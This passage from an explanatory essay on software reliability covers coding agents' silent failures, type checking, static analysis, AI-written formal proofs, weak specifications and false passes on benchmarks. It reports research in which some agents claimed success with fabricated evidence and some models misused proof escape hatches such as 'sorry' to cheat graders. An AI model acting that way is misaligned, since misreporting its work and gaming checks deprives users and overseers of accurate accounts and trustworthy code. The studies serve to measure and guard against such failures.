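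Some patterns the scanner flags are deliberate and harmless, and it cannot identify the author of a flagged line. Parris also did not match the files by purpose, although a web service needs more error handling than a mathematics library. The results also vary between samples. In an earlier comparison of 300 files per side, there was almost no difference for Python, and a single human-written TypeScript file contributed 22 of the 32 serious findings in its group.

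Parris also asked an AI model to review three of the files. On two of them, the model marked a pass for every check that the scanner had marked as a fail, seven on one file and eight on the other. Parris interprets this as the same tendency to hide failure, but the scanner may have flagged harmless code.

Newer evidence suggests that agents can make error handling either looser or stricter. For *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed functions from real projects and had four AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, rewrite them. The new versions passed the projects' existing tests, but some returned `None` where the human code raised an error, and others raised errors for input that the human code accepted. The researchers then looked at later tasks that an agent could complete on only one of the two versions. The odds that the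 agent failed on the AI version rather than the human one were 1.83 times as high when the AI version handled errors or checked input differently (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). An AI judge traced only about a fifth of the failures it examined to the changed behaviour, so other weaknesses in the same code may partly explain the higher odds.

Hidden errors can last a long time because tests rarely run error-handling code, so they can't detect when it returns a wrong value such as 0. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) measured which lines the tests ran in pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) written by coding agents. In Python, the tests missed 81% of the new lines inside error-handling blocks and 63% of ordinary assignments. In Java, they missed 86% and 16% respectively, although the Java sample had only 43 error-handling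 lines.

### What agents notice while they work

A coding agent has many chances to discover its mistakes as it works. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents use these chances in 1,794 runs, in which agents based on seven models from 2025 carried out tasks in a command-line terminal. For each of the 1,184 failed runs, human annotators working from an AI draft marked the mistake that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. Half of the failed runs contained the decisive mistake by step 7 and were past recovery by about step 12. The first visible sign typically appeared around step 16.

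In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a project folder managed by the version-control program Git. At step 2, its command to enter the folder failed without printing anything. GPT-5 carried on and built the whole site in the wrong place. The first error message, that the current folder was not a Git project, appeared at step 23.

Agents also ignore errors they can see. Visible error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Agents responded to at least one signal before the point of no return in 92% of the successful runs, but in only 37% of the failed ones. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success and backed the claim with fabricated evidence, usually after the run was past recovery. Task difficulty might explain part of this pattern, since harder tasks could make signals harder to interpret and failure more likely.

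Zhao and colleagues also used a second AI model to monitor the runs for failure. Like any other oracle, the monitor depended on the specification. It flagged 18.2% of the unrecoverable cases when it was given only the task's name, and 28.8% when it was given the task's main requirements. Detection improved most for failures in which the agent had neglected a stated requirement, rising from 3% to 22%.

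### Defects that nobody mentioned

Some mistakes produce no error signal during the task. For *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026), Patel, Liao and colleagues collected 212 cases in which a change to an open-source project introduced a defect that another change repaired a median of 88 days later. They gave eleven AI models the original task without mentioning the defect, then tested whether each model had completed the task and whether it had avoided the defect.

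On average, the models completed 60.7% of the tasks, but completed the task and avoided the defect in only 14.8% of cases. Claude Opus 5 did both most often, in 24.5% of cases. Qwen3.8 Flash Next completed the most tasks, 92.0%, and did both in 20.8% of cases. Defects that caused a visible error were somewhat easier to avoid. On average, the models did both in 18.5% of cases with these defects and 12.5% with silent ones.

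One task was to change the order in which a library processes a list of fields. Some users supply the fields as a generator, a Python object that hands out its values once and is then empty. After the change, the library read the values twice and found nothing the second time. Storing the values in a list first would fix this in one line, but all eleven models missed the problem.

Five of the models also tried to repair the defects after receiving a description of them. They succeeded in 91.2% of cases, compared with a combined 19.9% when the defect wasn't mentioned. The models could usually write the repair, so the hard part was noticing that the code needed one.

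These figures don't show that people are better at catching defects. The researchers chose only changes that later needed repair, so the people who wrote them had missed every defect and would score zero on the same measure.

### Twenty requests in a row

An unnoticed mistake matters more when an agent keeps building on its own work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten agents on 280 chains of twenty consecutive requests, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request started a new conversation, with the code as the previous one had left it. Hidden tests checked the code after each request, but the agents never saw the results.

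The agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of the chains, where a chain counted as complete if the final code passed all the tests. Claude Opus 5.5 completed the most chains (66.7%), followed by Claude Opus 5 (61.6%) and GPT-6 Astra (53.2%).

Much of the gap between 95% and 51% arises because the chance of a mistake compounds over many requests. An agent with a 95% chance of success on each of twenty independent requests would complete all of them without a mistake 36% of the time. The agents completed 39% of chains without a mistake, and 51% overall because they sometimes repaired earlier damage before the end.

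The stronger evidence is that after one undetected failure, agents' failure rate on the next request was 18 percentage points higher on average. Some of those requests were harder, but agents failed 9 to 19 points less often when they attempted the same requests on the human developers' correct code. Agent-written code that had passed the hidden tests was nearly as good a starting point as human code.

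The agents wrote and ran their own tests, but passing them barely lowered the chance of an undetected mistake. An agent that misreads a request can write tests based on the same misreading.

Reviewing finished code didn't solve the problem either. Each of the ten models judged 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong. On average, they were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter, but they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

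The benchmark covers only Python, many of its projects are small, and AI models wrote the requests from the developers' tests. Cuadron and Gupta had other models check that each request described what its tests required, but no person has reviewed all the requests.

### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to instruct the agent to write code that fails early and visibly. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, a guide for developers, recommends a prompt that forbids broad error handlers, silent defaults and "success-shaped fallbacks", and requires the model to pass errors on or report them. OpenAI tuned the whole prompt on internal tests but gives no figure for the effect of this instruction. Some programmers also have the agent reread its changes and replace any placeholder value with a descriptive exception. This seems sensible, since an agent may break a rule while writing and still spot the violation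 afterwards.

Better evidence exists on prompts that ask for more care in general. In the study of unmentioned defects, Patel, Liao and colleagues tried a prompt about edge cases and missing details, a self-review after the work was finished, and both together. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of tasks completed and the second is the percentage completed without the later defect.

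| Model | No extra step | Edge-case prompt | Self-review | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84 / 18 | 83 / 32 | 70 / 24 | 70 / 33 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78 / 25 | 75 / 33 | 68 / 36 | 65 / 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60 / 17 | 45 / 14 | 57 / 18 | 42 / 14 |

For the two stronger models, the edge-case prompt prevented many more defects with little downside. Self-review also prevented some, but it broke some correct work. Claude Sonnet 5 gained almost nothing from either. The benchmark doesn't penalise unnecessary precautions, so a prompt about edge cases could raise these scores while also adding more catch-all handlers to the code.

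Information from outside the agent helps more reliably. When Cuadron and Gupta sent a bare "verification failed" message after each failed request and allowed one attempt at repair, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. But the repairs sometimes broke other things, raising the share of chains in which a working test stopped passing by 3 to 9 percentage points. Naming the failed tests once helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message. Wrongly rejecting one correct piece of work in ten lowered the completion rate by at most 2 percentage points.

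These messages came from hidden tests, which most users don't have, but a user can still try each new feature before asking for the next one and describe exactly what went wrong. The software around the agent can also enforce a rule directly. In the experiments with faulty online data, most agents ignored evidence of a problem unless a prompt allowed them to give no answer, and only this enforcement worked reliably across models.

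The most direct way to check error handling is to cause an error on purpose. The 67 empty checks were discovered when someone deliberately broke a condition that a new check was supposed to guard, and the check still passed. A test for the stock function could rename the database table and require an exception, so the version that returns 0 would fail. Using such a test in a training task would also reverse the incentive in the reward calculation, because the program would earn its point for raising the exception instead of returning 0.

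## What compilers, static analysis and proofs can guarantee

Compilers, static analysers and proof checkers examine a program's text, so they can establish facts about every input, whereas a test run shows what the program does on one. Type checking gives the weakest of these guarantees, and a proof that the program meets a full specification gives the strongest.

### Type checking

A type is the kind of value an expression can have, such as a whole number, a piece of text or a list of numbers. A type checker works out these types before the program runs and rejects a program that, for example, divides a list by a piece of text.

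A language is type-sound if no program that passes the checker can make this kind of mistake while running. Proofs of soundness usually have two parts, progress and preservation. Progress means that a well-typed program that has not finished can always take another step. Preservation means that each step keeps the program well-typed, so an expression that the checker classed as a whole number can only produce a whole number. Together they ensure that the program never reaches a step that makes no sense, such as calling a number as if it were a function.

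This guarantee allows many runtime errors, because raising an exception counts as a step. When a Java program divides a whole number by zero or reads the eleventh item of a ten-item list, the language defines what happens next, so neither event violates soundness. An endless loop doesn't violate it either, since it always has a next step. Ordinary types can't rule out the division and list errors, because they don't distinguish zero from other whole numbers and usually don't include a list's length. Some popular type checkers aren't sound. TypeScript's designers deliberately left gaps in its type checking to keep the language convenient for JavaScript programmers.

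Wrong logic usually passes as well. If a programmer declares that the ratings function returns a number, a type checker accepts versions A, B and C but rejects D, the only correct one, because D sometimes returns text. If the declared result is "a number or text", the checker accepts all four. The second declaration is still useful because the checker will reject any page that does arithmetic on the result without first checking that it isn't text.

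Type checking can also stop an AI agent's faulty code before it does any damage. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent writes its actions as Scala code, and the compiler checks each piece of code as a whole before any of it runs. In one example, the agent has to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance. Its code subtracts the 50 but returns a sentence instead of a number, so the compiler rejects it and the balance stays at 100. In a language that checks types only at run time, the code could have changed the balance before the error appeared. The compiler would have accepted code that subtracted 5 instead of 50, because that code would still return a number. On a set of research questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the model's code.

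### Checking types while the model writes

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) applies type rules while the model is writing code. A language model writes code one token, or short piece of text, at a time. At each step, the model gives every possible token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Under the type constraint, the software also checks whether the program so far, plus the new token, could still become a well-typed program. If not, it sets that token's probability to zero and picks again.

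In one example, the partial program ends in `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` expects text. Without the constraint, the model CodeLlama 34B continued with a comma, which passes the number to the function and causes a compile error. The constraint forbids the comma but allows `.toString()`, which turns the number into text. The software finds such conversions by searching for a chain of operations that starts with a number and ends with text. The search skips very complicated types, so it may occasionally forbid valid code.

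The researchers tested six models on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises. When the models wrote programs from descriptions, compile errors fell by 74.8% on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP. Enforcing grammar alone would have removed at most 9.0% and 4.8%, because nearly all the errors concerned types. But the share of programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% on average in relative terms, so a model that solved 60% of the tasks would solve about 62%.

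These are the results for three of the models on HumanEval, with 636 programs each.

| Model | Compile errors, before | Compile errors, after | Passed tests, before | Passed tests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 103 | 44 | 29.1% | 30.2% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 86 | 28 | 41.0% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17 | 2 | 79.6% | 81.8% |

Only 2.7% of Qwen2.5's programs failed to compile, while about 20% failed their tests, so a perfect constraint could have raised its share of correct programs by at most 2.7 percentage points. Gemma 2 2B, the weaker model, had more compile errors. The constraint removed 59 of them, but the number of correct programs rose by only about 7 because the programs usually had other faults too.

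Mündler and colleagues applied the constraint only to programs that had failed to compile, so part of the improvement may come from the second attempt. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models make fewer compile errors, so the constraint would probably help them even less.

### Sound static analysis

Static analysis examines a program without running it, and type checking is a simple form of it. A sound static analyser gives a stronger guarantee about particular errors. For example, if it reports no possible out-of-range index, none can occur on any input.

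One common method works out an interval for each variable, meaning the lowest and highest values it could have. Suppose the shop's website counts how many customers gave each rating. It keeps the counts in a list of five items, with indexes 0 to 4, and first sets them all to zero:

```python
i = 0
while i < 5:
    counts[i] = 0
    i = i + 1
```

The analyser has to show that `i` is between 0 and 4 whenever the third line runs. It calculates which values `i` could have at each point in the loop, and repeats the calculation until the result stops changing.

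| Round | `i` at the test | `i` inside the loop | `i` after adding 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| 3 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| 4 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 1 to 4 |
| 5 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 | 1 to 5 |
| 6 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 4 | 1 to 5 |

The interval at the test combines the starting value, 0, with the last column of the previous round. In round 6, the test `i < 5` keeps the value 5 out of the loop. A seventh round would give the same intervals, so the analyser can stop. The index is always between 0 and 4, so the access is safe. If the programmer had written `i <= 5`, the interval inside the loop would have been 0 to 5, and the analyser would have reported a possible error.

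A list of a million items would need a million rounds, so after a few rounds real analysers extend the range of `i` to every number from 0 upwards, then use the loop's test to lower the upper limit. This gives the same answer here.

Intervals can also show that a division is safe. The length of the ratings list is 0 or more, so an analyser warns that version A might divide by zero. Version C's divisor is always at least 1, so an analyser that looks only for runtime errors reports none.

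Sound analysers also raise false alarms. Suppose a program divides by the change in a customer's rating, a whole number from −4 to 4, after checking that the change is not 0. The division is safe, but an interval can't leave out a number in its middle. After the check, the interval is still −4 to 4, so the analyser warns about a division by zero that cannot happen.

A more precise method could record the gap at 0, but no method can avoid every false alarm without missing some real errors. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property of what programs do, rather than how their text looks, that some programs have and others don't. No algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has such a property.

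No tool can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has an index error. If a program uses no lists and you add a final line that reads the eleventh item of a ten-item list, the new program has an index error exactly when the original finishes. A perfect detector of index errors could therefore determine whether any program without lists finishes, which no general method can do.

An analyser that always gives an answer must therefore be wrong about some programs. Designers of sound tools accept warnings about safe code, but designers of many everyday code checkers prefer to miss some errors, because programmers start to ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. A clean report from one of those checkers doesn't prove that the code is free of errors.

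### SPARK's levels of assurance

SPARK is a programming language for critical software, based on Ada. Its official guidance clearly distinguishes code without runtime errors from correct code. AdaCore, which develops tools for SPARK, lists five levels of assurance in *Applying SPARK in Practice*. Each level includes the guarantees of the levels below it. According to *Levels of Software Assurance in SPARK*, AdaCore and the technology company Thales wrote detailed guidance on these levels in 2016.

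| Level | Guarantee | Main extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | The code is valid SPARK | Avoid the features of Ada that SPARK excludes |
| Bronze | Variables have values before use, and data flows correctly | Run flow analysis and correct what it finds |
| Silver | No runtime errors | State which inputs each function allows, and the limits that numbers stay within |
| Gold | Key properties hold | Write those properties formally and prove them |
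| Platinum | Full functional correctness | Write the whole specification formally and prove it |

AdaCore's *silver level* guidance explains that programmers have to add preconditions, which the proof tool GNATprove then checks at every call. In a SPARK version of function A, the programmer would add the precondition that the list is not empty. GNATprove would then flag any call from a page that also lists unrated products. The programmer would also have to limit the length of the list, because the sum of a long enough list exceeds the largest number the variable can hold. The proof might also need a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop, which here could be that the sum of the first i ratings is at most 5i.

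Version C needs no precondition about empty lists. With the same limit on length, it reaches Silver although all its results are wrong.

For Gold, the programmer chooses properties that matter for the system's integrity. AdaCore's *gold level* guidance mentions conditions that data must always satisfy and rules about how a system may change state. For example, a lift's doors may open only after the lift has stopped. For the ratings function, the property could be that an average lies between 1 and 5. GNATprove could not prove this for B or C, but other wrong functions would still pass.

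Platinum requires a specification that defines the right result for every allowed input. The programmer would define the total of a list mathematically, then prove that the loop computes this total and that the function divides it by the number of ratings. According to *Levels of Software Assurance in SPARK*, proofs at the top two levels can need loop invariants, lemmas (smaller facts proved along the way) and ghost code (code that exists only to support the proof). The 2016 guidance describes only the four lower levels as relevant for companies starting to use formal verification.

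### How AI models write proofs

AI models can now do much of this extra work. The benchmark *AlgoVeri* (2026) divides a verified program into three parts: the program itself, a formal specification, and the material needed to prove that the program meets the specification. The main languages in this research are Dafny, Verus and Lean. In Dafny and Verus, which is for Rust programs, an automatic solver does most of the reasoning and the author supplies hints, such as loop invariants. In Lean, the author writes the proof as a series of commands, and a small program called the kernel checks the result. Users don't have to trust the model that wrote a proof, because the checker rejects any proof with an invalid step.

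Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, give the example of a loop that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n. The specification requires the result to equal n(n + 1)/2. The loop invariant is that after i numbers, the sum is i(i + 1)/2. This is true at the start, when both are 0. If it is true after i numbers, then adding the next number, i + 1, gives

i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2,

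which is the same formula for i + 1 numbers. The loop ends when i equals n, so the result is right for every n from 0 upwards, including values that nobody has tried.

In 2025, AI models still often failed at such proofs, especially in Lean. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) tested nine models on writing both a program and its proof from a formal specification. Counting a task as solved if any of the nine succeeded, the models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The best single model for each language solved 68%, 31% and 18%. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan et al., 2025) tested models on 189 small tasks in Lean. OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of them in one attempt, but successful proofs for only 4.9%.

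*EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an inexpensive model with no special training for proofs, proved 188 of those 189 VERINA tasks. On AlgoVeri, where it also had to write the programs, it completed all 77 tasks. It also proved 585 of the 600 statements in NTP4VC, a collection of proof tasks from program verification. Earlier general-purpose models had reached at most 24.3%, 23.4% and 3.0% on these three benchmarks. DeepSeek's model could work for hours and restart after a failure, but the average VERINA task cost only about 6 cents.

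Results on VeriContest, the benchmark of Rust programs from programming contests, improved just as fast. In May 2026, the best model, GPT-5.5, proved 14% of the programs correct in one attempt. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,007 by October. The typical proof took about three minutes and cost $1.20. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Opus worked in Lean instead of Verus and could revise its proofs. But Opus also solved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest proofs under the benchmark's own Verus procedure.

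AI systems still fail on many larger or harder proof tasks. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) introduces EasyProver, which proved or disproved all 189 VERINA tasks but proved only 1,054 of 2,000 harder statements about translated Rust programs. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write whole projects with many connected functions and prove them correct. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. The specifications it left unproved tended to depend on facts about the whole project that it had not worked out. Each run was limited to 90 minutes, and the test predates the newest models, so a current agent would probably do better.

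### When the specification is too weak

In most of these tests, people supplied the specification. A proof is only as useful as the specification it refers to, and it is easy to write one that permits wrong programs. This Dafny function is supposed to sort a list:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

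The `ensures` line is the specification. It requires that no item in the output be larger than a later one, which seems a reasonable definition of "sorted". But the function always returns an empty list. This meets the specification because an empty list has no items in the wrong order, so Dafny accepts the proof.

The obvious repairs don't go far enough. For the input [2, 1, 1], the right output is [1, 1, 2].

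| What the specification requires | A wrong output that it allows |
|---|---|
| Sorted | [] |
| Sorted, with the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| Sorted, with the same length and only values from the input | [1, 1, 1] |
| Sorted, with the same length and the same set of values | [1, 2, 2] |
| Sorted, with each value as often as in the input | none |

Only the last version excludes every wrong output. Writing it in Dafny takes one extra line, `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)`. A multiset records how often each value occurs, so Dafny then rejects the function that returns an empty list.

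Mistakes that make a specification too strict are easier to notice. If someone adds that line but types `<` instead of `<=` in the first condition, the specification forbids equal items in the output. No program can then sort [2, 1, 1], so every attempt at a proof fails, which gives people a reason to check the specification. The one VERINA task that DeepSeek's model did not prove had this kind of mistake, a missing precondition, and the model proved that the statement was false. When a specification is too weak, the proof succeeds without warning, much like a silent failure.

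Even specifications by experts often contain mistakes. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 human-written Lean specifications, and found 80 that were arguably wrong. The CLEVER team accepted every finding. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had badly translated ones.

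The evidence on AI-written specifications is mixed. In the CLEVER audit, agents wrote arguably valid specifications for 87% to 99% of the tasks, but the agents themselves judged the validity. *VeriBench* compares agents' theorems with reference theorems and reports that the three agents it tested covered at most 11% of the reference theorems. The true rate may be higher, because this comparison can reject a valid specification that is written differently. *VeriBench* calls writing specifications a bottleneck at least as severe as finding proofs.

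Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, show how misleading a high verification rate can be. They reproduced an earlier method in which an AI model writes Dafny code that other software converts to Python. On HumanEval, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no `ensures` line. Dafny had checked that these programs terminated and avoided errors such as using an invalid index, but not that their results were right. The guarantee was roughly SPARK's Silver level plus termination. Most of the programs were good, since 92.6% of all attempts passed the basic tests, but the proofs were not evidence of that.

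Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own system, which requires each part of a program to have a proof that refers to a separate specification. On two benchmarks, 11.5% and 14.8% of the fully verified Rust programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are a likely cause, but the researchers could not rule out faults in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust.

A specification can also describe the right output but omit a practical requirement, such as speed. Breen and colleagues verified programs for 75 easy contest problems, then converted them to Python and ran the original tests. Of the 75 programs, 32 passed, 39 ran out of time and 4 ran out of memory. None gave a wrong answer. The specifications set no limit on time or memory, so the AI could choose a slow method that was easy to prove correct. The conversion to Python also slowed the programs down.

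### What else a proof leaves open

Verification languages let programmers accept a statement without proof, for example with `sorry` in Lean or `assume` in Dafny. This is useful for unfinished work, but an AI model can misuse it to make an incomplete proof pass, so benchmarks have to check for it. In the Vero study, the grader rejected 14% of GPT-5.5's unproved specifications for cheating. Ganguly and colleagues use a separate program to rebuild the original statements, confirm that the model has not changed them, and reject any proof that contains a gap or an unapproved assumption.

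A verified function may depend on code that nobody has verified, such as a database, an operating system or a library. If a proof assumes that a database returns ratings between 1 and 5, and the database returns 50, the proof is still valid but no longer applies. A project that is only mostly proved can have a similar gap. If 13% of its specifications are unproved, the fault may be in the code they cover.

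The checking software can have faults too. Lean limits this risk by leaving the final check to its small kernel, so an error elsewhere in Lean is less likely to let an invalid proof through. Dafny and Verus depend on large automatic solvers, which are harder to inspect. Even a program with a valid proof can go wrong if the compiler translates it incorrectly or the computer executes it incorrectly, for example because a faulty memory chip changes a number.

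Proofs about a translated program also depend on the translation being accurate. For VeriContest, Serbanuta and colleagues converted both the Rust programs and their specifications into Lean. Tests could validate only 658 of the 1,007 converted specifications. An AI agent reviewed most of the others, though only a sample in some groups, and found none that was wrong or weaker than the original. The researchers also ran 105 of the converted programs on 19,555 test cases, and every result matched the Rust original's. This is good evidence that the translation works, but it is not a proof.

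## What passing a test suite shows

A test covers only one input, unlike a proof. What a test suite shows about other inputs depends on how the tester chose the tests and how well those tests detect wrong results.

### What a run of passes can rule out

The mathematics is simplest when the tester picks inputs at random. Suppose a program is wrong on a fraction e of the inputs it receives in use. The tester draws n inputs independently from the same source and recognises every wrong result. Each test passes with probability 1 − e, so all n pass with probability

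(1 − e)^n.

With e = 1%, ten tests all pass about 90% of the time, so ten passes are weak evidence against a failure rate of 1%. To reject a rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence, the tester needs enough tests that a program with a 1% failure rate would pass them all at most 5% of the time. The number of tests n must therefore satisfy 0.99^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07. The tester needs 299 passes and no failures.

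| Failure rate | Chance of passing 10 tests | 100 tests | 1,000 tests | Passes needed to reject this rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 | 29 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 29,956 |

For small failure rates, the number of passes needed is about 3 divided by the rate.

Even passing 299 tests doesn't show that a program is correct. A program that fails on 0.5% of inputs passes 299 tests about 22% of the time. A website that calls this program 10,000 times a day gets about 50 wrong results a day.

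The calculation also assumes the tester checks one finished program. A coding agent often revises its code until the tests pass, which makes a pass less informative. Suppose an agent writes ten faulty programs, each wrong on a different random fifth of the inputs, and runs the same ten tests on all of them. Each program has an 11% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 68%. Training that rewards passing tests selects programs in a similar way. Tests the agent has never seen avoid this problem, as long as the agent can't try again after failing them.

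### Why real tests are not random draws

Programmers usually choose test inputs deliberately, which can work much better than choosing them at random. An experienced tester tries the empty list early because empty lists often cause errors, and finds the crash in version A of the ratings function with one test. If only one product in a thousand had no ratings, random testing would need 2,995 draws to have a 95% chance of including one.

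Choosing test inputs deliberately can also work much worse. A thousand tests on products with ratings will never reveal A's crash, because only a product without ratings triggers it. The tests are also not independent, because one misreading of the specification can affect all of them.

The failure rate depends on who uses the program. Program A rarely fails in a shop where most products have ratings, but in a new shop it might fail on most products.

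The formula also requires the checks to detect every wrong result. If they detect only a fraction d of wrong results, the chance of passing rises to (1 − de)^n. For example, a program that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes 299 tests about 74% of the time if the checks detect one wrong result in ten.

### Scores that allow several attempts

A model can write a different program each time it gets the same task, so researchers often collect several. A common measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k programs passes the tests. If a model has written n programs and c of them pass, the estimate is

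pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen programs are failures.

Suppose a model writes ten programs, of which three are correct. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 30%. There are 252 ways to choose five programs from the ten, and 21 of them contain only incorrect programs, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

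Only pass@1 applies to a user who takes one answer. To benefit from the 92%, the user would need all five programs and a reliable way to recognise a correct one. Picking one of the five at random lowers the chance of success back to 30%.

Comparing pass@1 with pass@5 shows how consistent a model is. If a model solves 30% of tasks every time and the rest never, both scores are 30%. If it instead gets exactly three of ten generated programs right on every task, its pass@1 is still 30%, but its pass@5 is 92%. Epoch AI, a research group, charts pass@1 over four runs for the coding benchmark DeepSWE and includes pass@4 in the underlying data.

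Both measures are only as accurate as the tests. If one of the three passing programs is wrong, the true pass@1 is 20% and the true pass@5 is about 78%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers who improve a benchmark's tests run the improved tests on every system's stored answers and recalculate all the scores.

### False passes

A false pass is a wrong program that a test suite accepts. EvalPlus, a 2023 project, looked for false passes in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. It used an AI model to write new inputs and altered existing inputs to produce more, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes. It then discarded inputs that violated a task's precondition and ran a reference solution to get the expected outputs. The expanded suites had about 80 times as many tests and exposed wrong programs that the original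 tests had accepted.

Newer benchmarks use larger tasks from real projects, but many of them have the same weakness. In SWE-bench, also from 2023, a model receives the code of an open-source Python project and a report of a problem, and must write a patch (a change to the code). The patch should make one group of failing tests pass without breaking a second group that already passes. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

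Most of the tests that check the repair come from the pull request in which a person fixed the problem. The person wrote them to check that fix, so they may not catch other, faulty fixes. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a system for building websites. The task was to change how Django passes a password to a database program. The password has to be text, so the human fix converts it to text first. The original test tried only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed, although they fail when the password is a number.

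Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 write stronger tests for all 500 tasks. They ran these on 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents, collected at the end of 2025, and rejected 2,184, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. The researchers also read the new tests and found that those for 53 tasks required details of the human fix that a correct patch didn't need. They corrected those tests before counting. Excluding the 53 tasks still leaves 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%.

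Other audits have found fewer false passes. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites rates of 7.8% and 12.75% from two earlier studies. An older method for adding tests rejected only 105 of the 11,041 patches, but it probably missed many wrong ones. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that SWE-bench's grading ignored test files that the human fix hadn't changed, so some wrong patches passed despite failing tests that the project already had.

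Ordinary test suites can be much weaker than those of a benchmark. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (April 2026), Chong, Ahmed and colleagues gave three models 212 small tasks based on past changes to eight open-source C projects. They ran each project's test suite where they could. Two PhD students then independently compared every patch with the human one and traced it on relevant inputs, and they agreed on every verdict. These are the results for GPT-4o in the seven projects that had test suites.

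| Project | Patches that passed the suite | Patches judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| packcc | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| jansson | 15 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Collections-C | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| libhl | 13 of 19 | 11 of 20 |
| FFmpeg | 56 of 56 | 10 of 75 |
| wolfSSL | 17 of 17 | 3 of 22 |
| Bison | 5 of 20 | 10 of 24 |
| All | 124 of 157 | 60 of 186 |

FFmpeg, which processes audio and video, had 10 correct patches, so at least 46 of its 56 passes were false. The same subtraction for the other projects gives at least 69 false passes among the 124, or 56%. This calculation leaves out Bison, where fewer patches passed than were correct.

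Chong and colleagues explain that changes to these projects often came without a new test for the repaired behaviour. The suites therefore checked mainly that old features still worked, and a patch that does nothing can pass that check. In eight of the FFmpeg tasks, GPT-4o returned the code unchanged. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and had one attempt per task. A current agent would get many more of the tasks right, but the suites would be no better at detecting its remaining mistakes.

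Grading an agent that does nothing is an easy way to find such gaps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an audit that exposed real faults in a large benchmark by using a dummy agent that only repeated its instructions. These counts exclude working patches that maintainers would reject for other reasons. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines those patches.

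### False rejections

A false rejection occurs when a test suite rejects a correct program. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) looked for false rejections in the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they found.

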